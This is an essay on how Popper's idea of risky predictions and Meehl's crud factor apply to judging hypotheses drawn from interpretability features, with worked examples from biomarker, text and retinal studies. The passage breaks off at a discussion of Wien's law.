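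A shift away from the sun was not enough to support Einstein's theory, although this makes it sound as if it was. According to a footnote in the lecture, about half of Einstein's effect also follows from classical physics, if light consists of particles that gravity attracts. *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) gives Einstein's prediction as 1.75 arcseconds for light that just grazes the sun, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. The classical figure is therefore a little under 0.9 arcseconds. The astronomers had to distinguish between no bending, the classical amount and Einstein's amount. The direction of the shift could rule out only no bending, so they had to measure its size to decide between Newton and Einstein.

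### What a claim rules out

The general idea predates the lecture. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, translated from a 1934 book), Popper defined the empirical content of a claim as the class of observation reports that would contradict it. A claim that rules out more possible observations therefore has more content. He compared the claims that all planets move in circles and that all planets move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any observation that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, while an elongated orbit refutes only the circle claim. The circle claim is more precise and has more content. Likewise, a claim about all heavenly bodies has more content than the same claim about planets.

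The candidate claims about Alzheimer's can form a similar series. "The median fragment length differs between patients and controls" rules out only a difference of zero. "The median is shorter in patients" also rules out every longer median. "The median is three to five letters shorter in patients" also rules out most of the shorter medians.

Many claims cannot be ranked by content in this way. One observation could refute the claim that all planets move in circles without refuting the claim that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses, and another could do the reverse. Popper thought that putting all claims on one numerical scale of content would involve an arbitrary choice.

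Adding content to a prediction also makes it less likely to be true. Popper (1962) illustrates this with a weather forecast in *Conjectures and Refutations*. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" contains more information than "it will rain on Friday", but it cannot be more probable, because both parts must be true. Researchers who only want to be right can therefore stay with a broad feature label. Popper argued that scientists want informative claims and have to accept that these are more likely to be false.

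Testing a precise claim also requires a precise measurement. As Popper noted, no experiment can decide between two theories whose predictions differ by less than the measurement error. Goodfire's AUROC of 0.78 for fragment length came from only 25 people, and its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.1. Even if the true value were exactly 0.78, a study of that size would give a result between 0.77 and 0.79 only about 8% of the time. Predicting a result in that range would be risky, but mainly because of sampling noise, and a miss would be little evidence against the claim.

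### Popper's formula and Meehl's rainfall

Popper turned the idea of risk into a formula. Write $h$ for the hypothesis, $e$ for the result and $b$ for the background knowledge, meaning everything the researcher takes for granted during the test, including auxiliary assumptions such as a working instrument. Then $p(e,hb)$ is the probability of the result given the hypothesis and the background knowledge, and $p(e,b)$ is its probability given the background knowledge alone. He offered two measures of how severe the test is when the result counts as support for the hypothesis:

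$$S(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e,hb) - p(e,b)}{p(e,hb) + p(e,b)} \qquad\qquad S'(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e,hb)}{p(e,b)}$$

If the hypothesis makes the result certain and the result's probability given background knowledge alone is 0.01, $S'$ is 100 and $S$ is about 0.98. If that probability is instead 0.9, $S'$ is about 1.1 and $S$ is about 0.05. The two measures always rank tests in the same order, so Popper thought the choice between them mattered little. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* explains that the philosopher Deborah Mayo uses "severity" differently, to mean the probability that the test would have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

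Meehl reached a similar view through another philosopher, Wesley Salmon. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he wrote that a theory earns credit by predicting observations that, "absent the theory, would constitute damn strange coincidences." He gave the example of a weather theory. If the theory correctly predicts that it will rain sometime next April, nobody will be much impressed. If it correctly predicts which five days it will rain, people will be more impressed, and if it also gives the number of millimetres for each day, they will begin to take it very seriously.

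In a rainy country, some rain in April is almost certain with or without the theory, so $S'$ is close to 1. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of April's thirty days. If all of them were equally likely, a guesser would pick the right five about once in 142,506 attempts. Real rain comes in spells, which makes some sets of days much more likely than others, but a guesser who knew this would still nearly always fail.

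Meehl also gave credit for near misses, which are hard to fit into Popper's account of refutation. A forecast of 14 millimetres of rain on a day with 15 is strictly false, but it would be surprising to come so close without a good theory. Scientists can use Popper's idea of a risky prediction without accepting the rest of his philosophy. In a passage quoted on Wikipedia's *Talk:Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl said he had never met a scientist in any field who did not think this way, whether or not they had heard of Popper.

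### Risk as a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with a rival. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the rival is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis against the rival by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

Suppose a quantity could plausibly fall anywhere in a range of 20 units, and rival hypotheses spread their probability evenly over that range. One hypothesis assigns 90% to an interval of 2 units, to which the rivals assign 2/20, or 10%. A result inside that interval multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A directional prediction covers half the range, as Nalborczyk notes in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, so the rivals assign it 50%. Even if the hypothesis makes the direction certain, a correct prediction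 only doubles the odds.

| Prediction | Chance under the hypothesis | Chance under the rivals | Odds after a hit | Odds after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interval of 2 units | 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 1/9 |
| A direction | 90% | 50% | × 1.8 | × 1/5 |
| A direction, with certainty | 100% | 50% | × 2 | × 0 |

If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%, a hit on the interval raises its odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A hit on the direction, at 90% confidence, raises the probability only to about 17%. Four independent directional hits are needed to outweigh one interval hit, because each directional hit multiplies the odds by 1.8, and four multiply them by about 10.5, compared with 9 for the interval hit. This is the favourable case for directional tests. Meehl (1967) argued that better measurement makes directional tests in psychology easier to pass, while it makes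 the usual tests in physics harder.

Popper's $S'$ is the same ratio, except that its denominator may include the possibility that the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 10%, the probability of the result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and $S'$ is 5 instead of 9. The difference nearly disappears for hypotheses that are very improbable at the start.

The factor of 9 depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals spread their probability evenly over a range, and someone has to choose that range. A wider range makes the hypothesis look better supported. If the range were 200 units instead of 20, the same interval would give a factor of 90, even though the hypothesis and the result were unchanged.

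How risky a prediction is also depends on the scale over which the rivals' probability is spread, which is a practical version of Popper's point about arbitrary measures of content. Suppose a quantity lies between 1 and 100 and a hypothesis gives 90% probability to values between 1 and 10. If the rivals' probability is spread evenly over the values, about 9% falls in that interval, so a hit favors the hypothesis by a factor of 9.9. Spreading it evenly over the logarithms of the values puts 50% there instead and lowers the factor to 1.8. The logarithmic spread is often more realistic for quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude, such as gene activity.

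Most importantly, the predictions of real rival hypotheses tend to cluster. If the predicted interval has a 45% probability under the rivals because similar studies usually end up there, a result in that interval favors the hypothesis by a factor of only 2, no more than correctly predicting a direction would. It is much safer to name the rivals and work out what each one predicts, as the astronomers could in 1919. When the rivals are too vague for that, past measurements of the same quantity in comparable samples are a better guide than assuming all values are equally likely.

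The rival hypotheses should also be plausible, because it is easy to get a very large likelihood ratio over a hypothesis that nobody believes. *Ok, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl and* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, calls rejecting such hypotheses a waste of time and recommends building the best models available, gathering more data and improving the models. The post presents this as an alternative to both falsification and confirmation, though the process still involves "small falsifications every step of the way." Likelihood ratios suit this approach well because they compare models that everyone knows to be imperfect, without requiring anyone to declare one refuted.

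### Precise claims that earn little

Risk alone does not make a prediction good, because a wild guess can also be very risky. Someone might predict that the median DNA fragment in the blood of Alzheimer's patients will be 412 letters long, which rules out nearly every possible result. Popper faced a more extreme case in self-contradictory statements, which are maximally falsifiable because every possible observation contradicts them. He excluded them by requiring consistency, but that requirement does not exclude the 412-letter prediction, which is consistent but very unlikely to be true.

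Risk measures how much a success would be worth, not which claim a laboratory should test. Popper offered no rule for choosing and wrote that "every choice remains a risky guess." A laboratory that can run only one study also has to consider how likely the claim is to succeed. Evidence from inside a network can help by making some claims more probable than others.

A researcher can also add content to a claim that the test doesn't check. For example, a researcher might claim that a classifier based on fragment length will have an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 in a new cohort, and add that the difference in fragment length arises because dying brain cells cut their DNA in an unusual way. The longer claim rules out more, but both versions make the same prediction about the AUROC, so a correct prediction gives both the same likelihood ratio. It would be no evidence for the part about brain cells.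 A correct prediction should count only in favor of the part of a claim that the result could have contradicted.

A precise prediction is also not very useful if every rival hypothesis leads to the same one. "The most common fragment length in Alzheimer's patients will be between 165 and 169 letters" is narrow and probably true. But a researcher could easily derive this number from Pleiades and confirm it in thousands of people without learning anything about the disease, because DNA packing already leads biologists to expect a value near 167 in almost anyone's blood. A prediction about the *difference* between patients and controls would be more informative, because DNA packing affects both groups.

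A prediction can be risky without containing a number. Popper's examples of severe tests include Heinrich Hertz's discovery of electromagnetic waves, which Maxwell's theory had predicted. The test was severe because the waves were improbable given what was known before. In fields where most variables are at least slightly related, few yes-or-no predictions are that surprising, so predicting a number is usually the easiest way to take a comparable risk.

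### Numbers that fit data already known

A hypothesis that matches a precise number the researcher already knew is harder to judge. Philosophers call such a match accommodation rather than prediction, and disagree about whether it should count for less as evidence.

The case against accommodation is that a fit may be guaranteed. Any three points that do not lie on a straight line fit some circle, so, as Popper pointed out, it takes at least four observed positions to refute the claim that a planet's orbit is a circle. Someone who draws a circle through three positions and cites the fit as evidence has not tested anything. The same applies to a biologist who tries many cut-offs for "short" fragments and reports the one that best separates the patients. Popper therefore wanted researchers to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

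On the other hand, it seems odd that the date of a measurement should affect what it supports. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein derived this figure from his new theory, which had no constant he could adjust to match it. Many physicists consider this at least as impressive as the eclipse result. Under Popper's formula, taken literally, it would get no credit, because if the result is already part of the background knowledge, $p(e,b)$ is 1 and $S'$ cannot exceed 1.

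The likelihood ratio suggests a way to reconcile these views. Suppose a label covers ten candidate claims. Each gives 90% to a different 2-unit interval of the 20-unit range and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other nine intervals. Whatever the result, one claim will fit it and earn a factor of 9 over the rivals. But if the ten claims were equally probable at the start, that claim began with only a tenth of the label's probability. For the label as a whole, the probability of the observed interval is

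$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.1}{9} = 0.1$$

The rivals also assign this interval a probability of 10%, so the likelihood ratio for the label is exactly 1. The fit is no evidence for the label, because the data determined the interval. If a hypothesis implies one interval without being fitted to the data, a result in that interval favors it by the full factor of 9, even if someone measured the quantity decades earlier.

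This answer works in principle, but it requires an honest count of the alternatives, and even the researcher may not know how many there were, having dropped some without much thought. Publishing the prediction before the measurement removes most of the doubt, which is a strong practical reason to publish first even if the date has no importance in itself.

If a network trained on a dataset, its features may already reflect that data, even if the researcher has never looked at it. A number derived from Evo 2 about genomes in its training data could therefore look like a prediction but be an accommodation. To be safe, the test data should be new to both the researcher and the network.

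### The demand for refutable claims in interpretability

Popper's ideas reached interpretability well before researchers began proposing features as scientific discoveries. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) opened with a quotation from Popper and criticized the field for relying too much on intuition. Researchers often did not say what result they would expect if their hypothesis were true, or if it were false. They produced attractive pictures, inspected a few by eye and seldom measured anything. Leavitt and Morcos still saw a role for intuition, and thought an interpretability method could usefully suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test by other means.

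Their main example was the saliency map, an attribution map for images. A map that highlights a cat's ears can be weak evidence that the network recognizes cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos described experiments in which many methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. In many cases the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which has no information about the network. The map would probably have highlighted the ears whether or not the network used them, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Researchers using the maps needed to ask what a map would look like if their explanation were wrong; numbers alone would not have been enough.

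Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, still found that many mechanistic interpretations fell short of their standard that claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They consider newer methods that intervene on a network an improvement, because these more often lead to hypotheses that are at least weakly or moderately falsifiable. But changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not generalize to ordinary web text.

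They also give a hypothetical example in which all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men, and all the men are doctors. A neuron that is active on these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male". More sentences of this kind wouldn't help decide between the two labels, however many were added, because both labels predict the same activations. A sentence about a male nurse could help, because the labels make different predictions about it.

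Lee and colleagues define a falsifiable claim as one that tests could prove wrong. This is a useful minimum, but "patients have shorter fragments" meets it, and if shorter and longer fragments were otherwise equally likely, a correct prediction would at most double the claim's odds. They also want researchers to use a model's internals to predict which inputs will make it fail, which is potentially a much stronger requirement. Such a prediction would be risky if people without access to the internals expected the model to succeed on those inputs. It would still test a claim about the model, not one about patients or bacteria.

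## Why getting the direction right is weak evidence

Researchers who predict the direction of a difference usually also want the difference to be statistically significant. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that a worthless claim in psychology has a much higher chance of passing such a test than the 5% one might expect, and that this chance approaches 50% as studies get better.

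### Meehl's paradox

The argument depends on distinguishing a theory from the statistical hypothesis that researchers derive from it. A theory might be about unconscious processes or genes, while the statistical hypothesis is only that one group has a higher average than another. A p-value below 0.001 can be good evidence for that difference. Meehl thought that psychologists tended to transfer their confidence in the difference to the theory, as if the theory now had a probability of 0.999, although no competent psychologist would have said so outright.

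His first premise is that two groups almost never have exactly the same average. He gave the example of two seemingly unrelated things, how quickly schoolchildren can name colours and their father's religion. Religion correlates with social class, which correlates with vocabulary and with how much a child wants to do well on a school task. For the average speeds to be equal, all such influences would have to be the same in every religious group or cancel out exactly.

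The second premise is that researchers can increase a study's power with a larger sample, better measurements or a better design. If some difference always exists, a study with perfect power will always find a significant difference, so the prediction can fail only by getting the direction wrong.

Meehl estimated how often a worthless theory gets the direction right by imagining two urns, one containing every possible theory in a field and the other every possible experiment. Someone draws one of each at random and declares, for no reason, that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. Which group counts as "experimental" is also arbitrary, so the prediction is right half the time. If the experiments had perfect power, every correct guess would also give a significant result, and a worthless theory would pass half of its tests. Real studies have less power, which lowers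 this figure, but theorists usually know something about their subject, which raises it. Meehl did not think anyone could say in general which effect was larger.

In physics, better data have the opposite effect, a contrast known as Meehl's paradox. A physical theory typically predicts a value, and physicists check whether their measurement differs from it by more than the measurement error. As the error shrinks, fewer results are compatible with the theory, so a false theory is more likely to fail.

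### The survey of Minnesota students

Meehl supported the first premise with a survey of more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, which he was analysing with the psychologist David Lykken. They compared 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religion, club membership and interest in woodworking. Of all the pairs, 91% were significantly related, although only about 5% would be if none of the variables were related. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) gave slightly different figures of 57,000 students and 92% of 990 pairs. The median variable was related to 41 of the other 44.

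Some of the relations are easy to explain and others are baffling. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist, and 83% of Baptist students said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. Meehl also cited a personality questionnaire that about 25,000 men and 25,000 women completed at the Mayo Clinic. The sexes differed significantly on 507 of its 550 items, including whether people liked poetry and whether their hands and feet were usually warm enough.

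These figures are good evidence that correlations of exactly zero are rare, but they provide little information about how large the correlations are. With 57,000 people, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough for statistical significance, even though one variable then accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in the other. The size of such correlations determines how quickly a worthless theory approaches a 50% success rate.

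### How the hurdle changes with the sample

Suppose the true correlation between two variables is 0.02, and a researcher with a baseless theory is equally likely to predict a positive or a negative one. The researcher uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which counts only a significant result in the predicted direction as a success. With $n$ people, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the chance of success is approximately

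$$P(\text{success}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\big(0.02\sqrt{n} - 1.645\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\big(-0.02\sqrt{n} - 1.645\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors needed for significance. The first term covers guesses in the right direction, and the second covers guesses in the wrong direction that succeed through sampling error.

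The table compares this researcher with two others. One has a correct theory and predicts the direction of a true correlation of 0.2. The other has a baseless theory, predicts an exact value, and succeeds if the estimate falls within two standard errors of that value. For this last column, the true correlation is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

| People in the study | Baseless theory, direction | Correct theory, direction | Baseless theory, exact value |
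|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6% | 99% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 32% | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 1% |

With 400 people, the correct theory is about 16 times as likely to succeed as the baseless one, so a success is fairly strong evidence. With 100,000 people, it is only twice as likely. Success is stronger evidence in the small study because a correlation of 0.02 rarely reaches significance there, so a significant result suggests that the correlation is larger. More data is still useful, because the large study can easily distinguish 0.02 from 0.2, but a researcher who reports only the direction and the p-value leaves out that information. A prediction that also specifies a minimum effect or a pattern of several directions would use more of it.

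A reader commenting on *Ok, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl and* correctly objected that more data can make a directional test stronger, because a wrong prediction is more likely to be exposed. With 100,000 people, a guess in the wrong direction almost always produces a significant result against the theory, while with 400 it usually produces no significant result. If the correct theory also implied a correlation of only 0.02, it would be 1.7 times as likely to succeed as the baseless one with 400 people and twice as likely with 100,000, so a success would be slightly stronger evidence in the larger sample. Meehl's claim that successes become weaker evidence as the sample grows therefore holds when true theories imply larger effects than the background correlations.

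### The crud factor

In his 1990 monograph, Meehl called these background correlations the crud factor. He argued that they exist because every trait depends on many genes and experiences, which are themselves correlated. He thought this was true of the social sciences and arguably of biology. The correlations are real, so neither a stricter significance threshold nor a successful replication can rule them out as the explanation of a result.

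Meehl calculated how much background correlations might help a worthless theory in an ordinary study. Suppose the variables in some field have an average correlation of 0.30. A researcher picks two at random, splits people at the median of the first, and compares the two halves on the second. The halves average 0.8 standard deviations above and below the mean on the first variable, a gap of 1.6, so they differ by 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 standard deviations on the second. Meehl took 37 people per group as typical, based on several journals. A study of that size would detect the difference about 64% of the time, but a worthless theory would predict the wrong direction half the time. It would therefore pass about one test in three, six or seven times the 5% that psychologists had in mind. With an average correlation of 0.40, it would pass 43% of tests.

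Meehl thought that dividing by two was too generous to the researchers, because common sense improves their guesses. For example, anyone who works with ability tests knows that scores on them almost always correlate positively with each other. But a correlation of 0.30 may be too high for many fields. Meehl defended it with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between the scales of one personality questionnaire. He acknowledged that scales from the same questionnaire can correlate partly because people answer them in the same way.

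Pilot studies can remove most of the remaining risk. Many psychologists first run a small version of a study, drop the project if the trend goes the wrong way, and otherwise choose a sample large enough to make a trend of that size significant. Meehl described an extreme case in which everyone does this with unlimited resources, so every worthless theory that reaches a main study succeeds. He admitted that nobody knew how far real research was from this "nightmare case".

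In feature-based discovery, researchers often select features that correlate with an outcome in the training data, note the sign of each correlation, and check that sign on held-out data. If the true correlation is 0.02, a training set of 10,000 cases will give the right sign about 98% of the time, and a test on 100,000 new cases will almost certainly confirm it. Holding out data protects against patterns that arose by chance in the training set, but not against a background correlation present in both sets.

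### Hypotheses from features of text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) automates this procedure. Its tool, HypotheSAEs, converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists. A regression then selects 20 features that together predict an outcome. For each feature, a language model compares ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. The model's description of the difference, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", becomes the hypothesis.

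Movva and colleagues used three real datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article from the website Upworthy, labelled by which got more clicks; restaurant reviews with star ratings; and speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, labelled with the speaker's party. To test the hypotheses, they had a second language model mark which of the 20 concepts appeared in each held-out text. They then put all 20 into one regression and counted those with a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses. The count includes significant results in either direction.

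This is a better test than many feature labels get. The regression uses the concepts that the second model found in the texts, without the feature activations, so it tests whether the label's wording alone predicts the outcome. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for three competing methods. The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* also tested three variants without the autoencoder, which each produced 23 to 30 significant hypotheses. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) treat the method as a main example of what autoencoders are good for, after autoencoders had done worse than simple baselines at detecting concepts specified in advance. It therefore matters how much evidence a count of significant hypotheses provides.

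The significant hypotheses vary widely in effect size. The table lists six of the 15 about speeches. Its second column is the Republican share of speeches with the concept minus the Republican share of speeches without it. The correlation can be calculated from this difference and the AUROC, because for two yes-or-no variables its square equals the difference multiplied by (2 × AUROC − 1).

| Concept in the speech | Difference in Republican share | AUROC | Approximate size of correlation |
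|---|---|---|---|
| Criticizes Republican leadership or policies | −45 points | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Criticizes government policies or actions | −29 points | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Contains "I ask unanimous consent" | +30 points | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Discusses illegal immigration | +15 points | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Mentions freedom or liberty | +6 points | 0.50 | below 0.03 |
| Discusses economic growth | +1 point | 0.50 | below 0.02 |

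By this calculation, neither freedom nor economic growth would have passed the threshold if the researchers had tested it alone, but both passed in a regression that also accounted for the other 19 concepts. Each of the six adds one to the count, although the first correlation is at least 15 times as large as the last.

The third hypothesis illustrates the crud factor. Senators use "I ask unanimous consent" for routine requests. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party schedules most of the business, so the phrase probably reflects which party was in charge. It could easily become a sign of a Democratic speaker after an election that changed the majority. But if someone had derived the hypothesis from a theory that conservatives value consensus, the result would have looked like a successful prediction.

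For headlines, the AUROCs of the significant hypotheses ranged from 0.51 to 0.58, and all 20 concepts together reached 0.69. These effects are small, but they add to earlier research. All 15 significant hypotheses remained significant after Movva and colleagues controlled for five that another team had found, and adding the 15 to those five raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70. The effects for restaurant reviews were much larger. Reviews that mentioned food poisoning had ratings 2.3 stars lower on average, and complaints about service explained 61% of the variation in ratings. No plausible background correlation is that strong, but it was already obvious that people who complain about the service give fewer stars.

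A crud-factor baseline would show how many hypotheses pass without any insight behind them. If the true correlations were all zero, the expected number of significant results among the 60 hypotheses would be about 0.15. Suppose instead that every concept had a small background correlation with the outcome, and that the researchers tested each alone on the held-out 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches. About 8 of the 60 would be significant if the correlation were 0.02, about 25 if it were 0.03, and about 52 if it were 0.05.

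The tool probably does better than such a baseline. If nearly every concept passed, the competing methods should have scored higher than 20 to 24, although overlap between their concepts also lowers their counts. Selecting 20 features at random, labeling them the same way and running the same regression could settle the question. The variants without an autoencoder can't replace this test, because the researchers also selected those features for their ability to predict the outcome.

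Two later papers improve parts of the procedure. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes the selection step account for variables the researcher names, which could include the chamber and the party in control. This can remove known sources of background correlation, but Meehl was also worried about the many sources nobody has listed. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines generating many hypotheses with formal tests designed for large numbers of them. Such tests can limit how many findings are due to chance, but they do not reduce the crud factor, which does not come from chance.

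### Sex differences in the retina

An older example comes from medical images. Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists had not known how to do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained such a network, studied visualizations of what influenced its decisions, and proposed 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine of the hypothesized differences were significant in a second dataset, and five of those were also significant in a third. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of one quadrant. The region around the optic disc was also darker.

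With a 5% threshold, chance alone would have produced fewer than one success on average in the second dataset, so at least some of the differences are real. But the sexes also differed on 92% of the items in Meehl's questionnaire, and a team that measured 14 arbitrary properties of the retina might have found several differences too. Four of the five differences concern the extent of the blood vessels, so those four may share a cause, such as a difference in eye size. For a useful baseline, the researchers could apply the same two rounds of testing to retinal measurements chosen without looking at the network. They would also need to compare the sizes of the differences, since significance alone could favour whichever measurements were least noisy.

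The strongest evidence came from a further experiment in which the team taught 26 ophthalmologists to use the new signs. They performed at chance before the training and significantly better afterwards. This improvement shows how well doctors can use the signs together, so it cannot replace an effect size for each one. Still, people could hardly learn to use differences as small as a correlation of 0.02, so the experiment is some evidence that the differences are larger than that.

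### Evidence for an effect and evidence for a theory

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that Meehl confuses evidence for an effect with evidence for a theory. In *Heads I win, tails you lose*, she criticizes a 1978 passage in which Meehl complained that researchers celebrate when a prediction succeeds but keep their theory when it fails, and compared them to astrologers. Mayo calls his complaint "a confusion of logic". If a study has little chance of detecting an effect, failing to find it is weak evidence that the effect is absent, but finding it can still be good evidence that the effect is real. She adds that if astronomers had found no bending of starlight in 1919, they would rightly have blamed the difficulty of measuring such a small shift.

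Mayo is right about effects, but the passage she criticizes is about a substantive theory. Meehl could accept that a significant result establishes a difference and still deny that it strongly supports the theory that predicted the direction. In his 1967 paper, he explicitly distinguishes these two claims and blames other psychologists for confusing them, so her criticism seems unfair.

The objection is more useful as advice on reading results. The held-out data are good evidence that headlines that mention surprise get more clicks, and the crud factor is no reason to doubt this. But the data don't establish that readers click *because* they enjoy being surprised. The same result would follow if these headlines also tended to be more concrete or to withhold more of the story.

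### How large the background correlations are

Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, found widespread confusion among psychologists about what Meehl's crud factor is, and noted that it gives researchers a convenient excuse to dismiss small effects they do not like. They also discussed whether anyone could prove that the crud factor exists or estimate its size, and illustrated how researchers might do so in large datasets.

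This criticism matters a great deal for any real study, although it does not affect the limit of 50%, which requires only that correlations are not exactly zero. With 10,000 people, a baseless directional guess succeeds 13% of the time if the background correlation is 0.01, 32% if it is 0.02 and 50% if it is 0.05. Meehl wrote that neither he nor anyone else had accurate information about the average size of this correlation in a given field. So someone who calls a result "just crud" without estimating that size is also making an untested claim.

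Researchers who work with autoencoders can measure the background level of correlation more easily than Meehl could. A dictionary contains thousands of features, and correlating a random sample of them with the outcome shows how strong correlations typically are in that dataset. Researchers could then compare a selected feature's correlation with this distribution instead of with zero. The features overlap, so they are not thousands of independent measurements, but the comparison would still be informative.

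However, it would need far more people than the Alzheimer's study had. With 25 participants, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.2, which would hide most background correlations. If there are equal numbers of patients and controls, a correlation of 0.02 with the diagnosis corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.51, so a background correlation of that size could not explain Goodfire's AUROC of 0.78 for fragment length. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67, which is within Goodfire's confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.95. Nobody has measured how large the background correlations are in this case, so we don't know whether the crud factor is a serious rival explanation.

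### Practical predictors

Meehl exempted purely practical claims from most of his criticism. Psychologists who want to know whether a sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide risk do not need a theory of why it does. A background correlation is as useful to them as any other if it is strong enough.

Many biomarkers may fall under this exemption. A hospital that uses fragment length to detect Alzheimer's needs to know how often the test is right, but it doesn't need to know why the test works. For this purpose, Goodfire's AUROC is the relevant result, and Meehl's paradox doesn't undermine it. The exemption doesn't cover claims that fragment length reveals something about how the disease kills cells.

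A statistically significant result in the correct direction is not enough to support a practical claim. In his old files, Meehl found studies of psychological tests that he had never submitted for publication. Their results were significant, but the groups overlapped too much for the tests to be of practical value.

Background correlations may also change from place to place. A predictor that works because of local referral patterns or laboratory procedures could fail in another hospital, much as "I ask unanimous consent" could become associated with a different party. Understanding the mechanism can help researchers judge where a predictor will work. Without that understanding, they have to test it in each new setting.

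### Randomized experiments

Random assignment weakens Meehl's argument, because it breaks the link between the treatment and the characteristics participants already had. In 1967, Meehl thought the argument was still fairly strong for experiments, although he expected the differences between groups to be smaller. Almost any treatment affects attention, arousal or motivation at least slightly, and those affect performance on almost any task. For example, he was confident that a large enough study would find a difference between hungry and well-fed people in naming colours, although no interesting theory connects hunger with colour naming.

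By 1990 he was more cautious and said that the crud factor does not apply to pure experiments, though he mentioned in a footnote that Lykken and several graduate students thought this too conservative. He still applied it to experiments whose conclusion depends on how a treatment interacts with an existing trait, such as whether stress affects introverts more than extraverts, because researchers can't assign people to be introverts.

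When researchers test a hypothesis derived from a feature, it also matters what they randomize. Upworthy showed different headlines to randomly chosen readers, so differences between readers cannot explain why one headline did better. But Upworthy did not randomize which headlines mentioned surprise. Editors wrote each headline as a whole, so those that mention surprise may differ from their alternatives in many other ways. An experiment on surprise itself would add or remove mentions of surprise in existing headlines, change as little else as possible, and randomly assign readers to the two versions.

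## Predictions stronger than a direction

Researchers who can't run a randomized experiment can still make a directional prediction riskier by adding to it. Meehl's 1978 paper lists several kinds of prediction that rule out more than a direction does. He thought the best evidence came from estimating the same number in several separate ways, even with rough tolerances. When that wasn't possible, he recommended predicting ranges, orderings, second-order differences, the peaks and valleys of a curve, or function forms. He did not rank these weaker kinds, and how risky each one is depends on the case.

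### Meehl's list

An ordering states how several values rank. Someone might predict that the share of short DNA fragments in the blood is lowest in healthy people, higher in people with early symptoms of Alzheimer's, and highest in diagnosed patients. Any two groups in the wrong order would refute this. Three groups have six possible orders, so a blind guess is right one time in six. But people with early symptoms will probably fall between the other two groups on almost any measure that the disease affects. In that case, predicting the ordering is hardly riskier than predicting only the direction.

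An interval prediction gives a range, and a value outside that range refutes it. A second-order difference is a difference between two differences. For example, one might predict that the gap between patients and controls is larger among carriers of the gene variant APOE ε4 than among non-carriers. Equal gaps or a larger gap among non-carriers would refute this. A blind guess is still right half the time, but the prediction can help to exclude rival explanations. If the gap arose only because the patients' samples waited longer in the laboratory, it should be about the same in carriers and non-carriers.

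A prediction can be about where a curve is highest or lowest, or how its peaks compare. Meehl imagined a theory which implies that a graph has three peaks, that each is higher than the one before, and that the first two are closer together than the last two. A graph with two peaks would refute the theory, as would three peaks with the wrong heights or spacing. Even if everyone expected three peaks, only one of the six possible height orders and one of the two possible spacings would fit the theory. A blind guess would therefore succeed about one time in twelve, even though the theory contains no measured quantity.

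A function form is the shape of the relation between two quantities, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve. Meehl's example was Wien's law, which physicists used in the early history of quantum theory. If $u$ is the energy of the radiation inside a hot cavity at wavelength $\lambda$ and temperature $T$, the law can be written as

$$\lambda^5\, u(\lambda, T) = f(\lambda T)$$

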